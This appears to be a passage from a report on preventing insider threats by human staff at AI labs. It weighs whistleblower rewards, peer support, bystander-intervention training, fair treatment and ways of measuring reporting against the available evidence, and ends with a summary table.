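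The relationship between the people involved may explain the difference. Fiorin notes that laboratory participants are usually strangers, while the school staff in his study had to name people they worked with every day, often in small communities. A researcher who reports a teammate is in much the same position as the school staff. Someone who exposes a company's fraud may also lose their career, so a large payment can seem like compensation.

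Rewards from outside the company can also reduce internal communication about problems. McCombs School of Business' *For Whistleblowing, Bigger Rewards Can Backfire* describes a mathematical model in which managers who discover a defect decide whether to tell a worker who could fix it. If the reward for going to a regulator is very large, managers keep the defect to themselves. *Environmental governance and whistleblower rewards* raises the related concern that staff will skip internal channels to claim the money. A lab can't control government rewards, but it should watch for managers telling safety staff less.

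Carleton University researchers who interviewed staff at financial firms recommended incentives for reporting, according to Davison. For a lab, a cash reward for reporting colleagues seems unwise. Many researchers are well paid, so the reward would have to be large to interest them, and an accused person could then argue that the witness had a financial motive to lie. The lab would do better to cover the expense of reporting, for example by paying for independent legal advice or promising that a reporter who has to change teams won't lose unvested shares. This support wouldn't depend on whether the colleague was guilty.

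### Help before punishment

Some people who could cause harm are ill or in trouble, and a colleague may notice long before anything happens. In March 2015, the co-pilot of Germanwings flight 9525 deliberately crashed the plane in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. According to a training company's announcement, 50SKYSHADES's *Welcome a pilot peer support program by BAA Training*, he had suffered from depression and suicidal thoughts without telling his employer.

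The crash led European regulators to require every commercial airline to offer pilots a support program by February 2021, as Forbes, Bor and Bekker explain in *Competency-Based Peer Support in Aviation*. *Peer support programmes*, by Fielding, a welfare representative for the British pilots' union, explains that ordinary pilots learn listening skills and mental health first aid, and that psychologists run the program independently of management and the union. A pilot who is drinking too much or can't sleep can therefore talk to someone who knows the job but has no power over their career.

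The program normally keeps what a pilot says confidential. According to *Pilot Support Programme*, confidentiality has limits when safety could be at risk, and programs need clear procedures for passing on those cases. Pilots have to know the limits in advance, or they will see the first case that goes to management as a betrayal.

The evidence that peer support works is limited. EASA (2025), the European aviation safety agency, reported in a presentation that 93% of the operators in a 2023 survey used peer support and that airplane operators were positive about it. But the law requires operators to have a program, so the 93% figure mostly reflects compliance. Forbes and colleagues describe the published research as scant. *The Role of Peer Support and Its Contribution as an Effective Response*, a South African study, is based on nine interviews.

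Neil Greenberg, a professor quoted by Pilot Career News, says people are far more likely to open up to a peer than to a senior colleague. That seems right, but the Germanwings co-pilot who crashed his plane had hidden his illness, and he might have hidden it from a peer too. Such crashes are too rare for any study to measure how many a peer support program prevents. The better argument for these programs is that they help many people who would never have crashed a plane.

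A lab could train a few volunteers from different teams and hire an outside psychologist to supervise them. An employee worried about a colleague's drinking could ask a volunteer for advice instead of having to either say nothing or go to the security team. The program must not give the security team its notes or the names of people who use it. The lab should list the exceptions, such as a threat of violence or a stated plan to damage a model, on a single page.

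### Stepping in with a colleague

Police departments have tried teaching officers to step in when a colleague is about to make a mistake or use unnecessary force. According to Georgetown Law's *ABLE*, the psychologist Ervin Staub, other experts and the New Orleans police developed one such program, Ethical Policing Is Courageous (EPIC), in 2014. Officers in the program practice intervening. The department also involved its leaders and set up protections for officers who intervene, according to Police Foundation (2021). Georgetown later built a national version, Active Bystandership for Law Enforcement (ABLE).

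The method relies on making intervention ordinary. If all officers have had the same training, "I'll take over here" sounds less like an accusation because both officers have practiced stepping in this way. The Baltimore Police Department's *ABLE* describes how the department trains all its officers every year and has given awards to those who prevented a colleague's misconduct. Such an award probably causes less resentment than a bounty, because the colleague has avoided trouble and nobody has profited from a punishment.

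More than 400 agencies have adopted ABLE, but Georgetown University's *Workforce Development & Wellbeing* acknowledges that there is little rigorous evidence that it changes officers' behavior. The university's researchers are running a trial that randomly assigns groups of officers to receive the training or not, then compares complaints and use of force. Georgetown Law calls EPIC successful, but New Orleans was also carrying out court-ordered police reforms at the time, so it is hard to attribute any improvement to EPIC alone.

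Evidence from similar training has the same weakness. The U.S. Army's *I've Got Your Six* describes an evaluation in which soldiers knew more about intervening after a course and felt confident that they could do it, and 83% would recommend the course. Their confidence after the course doesn't show that they will intervene with a superior months later.

Lab staff would need to practice with emergencies that could happen in their own work. A junior engineer could rehearse telling a senior researcher, "Stop, that command deletes the evaluation records." Senior researchers should take part and say beforehand that they want people to stop them.

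### When to talk to the colleague first

Talking to the colleague is usually the best response to a mistake. Someone who has skipped a review by accident can fix it in minutes, while a report would cause them days of worry. The same is true when a colleague is struggling personally, because they need an offer of help and have little to gain from hiding evidence.

If the colleague is a real saboteur, the same conversation warns them, and they can delete files, invent a better excuse, or finish copying the model weights that night. The person who notices something usually can't tell whether they are dealing with a saboteur.

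Whether to ask a colleague about their behavior before reporting it may depend on what they could do with the warning. If the lab automatically copies its logs to a store that nobody on the team can change, a warned saboteur can't erase much, and asking is fairly safe. If the person has just sent model weights to an outside account, an hour's notice may be enough to make the loss permanent, so the colleague who noticed should go straight to the security team. A lab can therefore make it safer to ask first by protecting its records, which it has other good reasons to do.

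The police training is meant for the moment before harm occurs, when stopping the act matters more than learning the motive. Suppose a researcher sees a teammate typing 98% into a safety summary and asks, "Wasn't that 80%?" A dishonest teammate may thank them and correct the figure, just as an honest one would, and the lab will never learn that someone tried to falsify a test.

That is a drawback, but usually one worth accepting, since the lab gets a correct summary. If the teammate instead argues, changes the subject or enters the false figure later, the researcher has learned something important and should report it. Acts on the lab's list of things to report at once should still be reported even if a colleague has stepped in. Otherwise a colleague could quietly stop a theft and leave the thief with access to try again.

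### Fair treatment as prevention

All these measures depend on someone noticing a problem. A lab might also prevent some insiders from turning against it by treating them well. *The Critical Role of Positive Incentives for Reducing Insider Threats* (Moore, Perl and colleagues, 2016), from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, argues that organizations rely too heavily on restricting, watching and punishing staff, which can alienate people and make the danger worse.

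The researchers began with three incidents in which disgruntled insiders deliberately caused harm. Using public sources, they rated each insider from −2 to +2 on engagement with the job, connection to coworkers, and perceived organizational support, which is how much people feel their employer values them, cares about them and treats them fairly. Perceived support was negative in all three cases, engagement in two, and connection to coworkers in only one. Two of the insiders got on fairly well with colleagues while harming their employer, which suggests that unfriendliness is a poor warning sign.

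Three cases can't establish a pattern, and the raters knew how each had ended. The team therefore surveyed members of an information-sharing group for people who work on insider threats. It received usable responses from 23 organizations, one from each. Respondents estimated how supported and fairly treated staff felt, and how often staff committed acts such as computer sabotage and theft.

On the survey's five-point scales, organizations that scored one point higher on support scored about one point lower on misconduct on average (slope −1.04), but the size of this relationship is very uncertain (95% confidence interval −2.71 to −0.41). For fairness, the slope was −0.35 (interval −0.78 to −0.12).

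The correlation has several possible explanations:

- Poor treatment may lead people to misbehave, as the researchers suspect.
- Misconduct may come first, if an organization that has suffered thefts brings in strict controls that make staff feel distrusted.
- Good managers may both support their staff and run tight security, so that the support itself makes little difference.
- The same person judged both the mood and the misconduct, and someone who dislikes their employer may rate both badly.

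Only 22% of the respondents answered every question, and the researchers estimated the missing answers statistically. They say that the result may not apply to other organizations and that they haven't shown cause and effect.

Moore and colleagues also built a computer simulation of an organization with about 1,000 people. It produced six insider incidents in 20 years, and about half as many when staff became satisfied more readily and dissatisfied less often. But they had assumed that dissatisfaction leads to attacks, so the simulation doesn't test whether it does.

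They also assumed that only 0.2% of disgruntled employees, or 1 in 500, attack in a given year. Even by that estimate, so few attack that it makes more sense to treat all employees better than to watch the unhappy ones.

Later work hasn't filled the gap. In *Enhancing Nuclear and Radiological Security in Polarized Times*, Baweja, Dunning and Rogers (2025) looked for research on what makes an organization vulnerable to insiders and found that most studies of deliberate attacks focus on the individual. They identified abusive leadership and unfair treatment as likely risks, based on broader research on workplace misconduct.

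At a lab, fair treatment might mean explaining why a project lost its computing budget, letting people appeal a denied promotion, and removing managers who bully. Fair treatment is the easiest measure to justify on weak evidence, because it would be worth doing even if it prevented no thefts. It may also raise reporting, as the survey of restaurant staff suggested.

### Whether more reports mean fewer problems

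As with Edmondson's hospital units, a company with many internal reports may have more problems or may just hear about more of them. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) examined nearly two million reports from more than 1,000 US public companies. Companies with more reports had fewer serious lawsuits and government fines, and the amounts were smaller.

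*Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), an earlier summary of the research, compares companies that differed by one standard deviation, a typical gap between companies, in how actively they used their reporting systems. Over three years, the more active company had 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and paid 20.4% less in settlements. Active companies did not have more staff going to regulators.

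Stubben and Welch think companies with more internal reports face fewer lawsuits because managers learn about problems early enough to fix them, which is plausible. But companies that actively used their reporting systems also tended to be older and more profitable, and were less likely to have weak governance. A well-run company may both encourage reports and avoid lawsuits for other reasons. A company might also settle complaints quietly before anyone sues, which would reduce lawsuits without reducing misconduct.

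According to Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing*, the study's measure of active use included how much detail people gave and how often managers followed up, as well as the number of reports. The benefit may therefore come largely from managers reading the reports they receive. The data came from NAVEX, which has a commercial interest in the result, although this doesn't make the data wrong.

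The study may understate the benefit of reporting, because companies with more misconduct should have both more reports and more lawsuits. Its results make it much harder to argue that a busy reporting line is a bad sign. But many of the reports concerned harassment, workplace safety or accounting, so a lab can't use the study to estimate how many thefts of model weights more reports would prevent.

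### Measuring whether a program works

A lab would be making a mistake if it responded to this research by setting managers a target number of reports. Managers can reach a high target by encouraging complaints about odd behavior, and a low one by discouraging everyone from reporting. In an article hosted by NAVEX Global (2018), Stubben and Welch say that many executive teams had a goal of zero reports, which is easy to achieve if employees don't know about the system or don't feel comfortable using it.

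Report counts can mislead even when nobody manipulates them. The SEC received 24,980 tips in 2024, but about 14,000 came from two filers, according to WeMoral's *Should whistleblowers be rewarded for their information?*. Security Magazine reports that in 2018, companies tracking every route, including conversations with managers, recorded 2.1 reports per 100 employees, while those tracking only phone and web reports recorded 1.1. A lab could therefore roughly double its count by recording more of the reports its employees already make.

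A better measure is the share of people who reported a problem among those who saw one. In the honor code survey, almost the same share of students had reported someone at both types of college, and a difference appeared only after accounting for how many had seen cheating. A lab could run an anonymous survey every year that asks staff whether they have seen concerning behavior and whether they reported it, with a few plain examples of what counts.

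Even at a large lab, the survey would give only a rough estimate of the reporting rate. If 60 employees had seen a serious act and half of them had reported it, chance could easily move the result by a dozen percentage points from one year to the next. Several of the 60 might also have seen the same event, which would make the estimate less reliable. The survey should therefore also ask people why they didn't report, since a lab can act on the reasons without knowing the exact rate.

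A lab can learn what people do by staging harmless incidents, as MITRE did with fake recruiter messages. For example, a volunteer could ask colleagues to lend a password, or put an obviously false figure in a draft test summary, to see whether anyone speaks up. The person must be a volunteer because planting evidence against an employee who doesn't know about the test would be cruel, and colleagues might remain suspicious of that employee even after the test is explained.

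Tests can also damage trust. The lab should tell staff that it runs them, share the result soon after each one, and never punish anyone for missing one. If tests are too frequent, staff may start treating every odd request as a test, including the real ones. Running only a small number each year would limit this risk, but it would also make changes in the reporting rate harder to interpret. If staff report 8 of 20 tests one year and 12 of 20 the next, the improvement could easily be due to chance.

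Response time is simpler to measure. The lab should record how long a reporter waits for a reply from a person, how long it takes to limit dangerous access, and how long the accused waits for a decision. It should examine the slowest cases as well as the typical one, since one serious report left unread for a month matters more than a good average. Someone outside the team could reread a random sample of closed files to discourage investigators from rushing cases to improve the figures.

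Dickerhoof and colleagues recommended that the Defense Department build a dashboard showing current figures on incident reports. A lab's version should also show confirmed events that nobody reported, or it will encourage people to treat the number of reports as the goal.

A lab with many teams can test a measure more rigorously. For example, it could give half the teams, chosen at random, the scenario training in January and the rest in July, then compare how the two groups handle test incidents in the months between. It should also compare whether people in each group still admit mistakes and disagree openly in meetings. If the training makes people more guarded, the lab should change it, even if reporting rises.

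The table rates each measure for use in a frontier lab.

| Measure | Strength of the evidence that it works | Risk to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to report a short list of acts | Moderate: college surveys and a laboratory experiment | Low for a short, clear list; high for a vague one |
| Clear examples and practice scenarios | Weak: mostly expert advice | Low if most examples end innocently |
| Telling reporters the outcome | Indirect: a field experiment on whether reports can have consequences | Low if the lab protects the accused's privacy |
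| Cash rewards for reporting colleagues | Mixed: the closest field experiment found that they backfire | High |
| Confidential peer support | Weak: widely used but little studied | Low unless the security team can see the notes |
| Training in stepping in | Weak: people like it, but its effect on behavior is uncertain | Low |
| Fair treatment | Weak: three cases and a small survey | Very low |
| An active reporting line with real follow-up | Moderate: a large study, but only a correlation | Low unless the count becomes a target |
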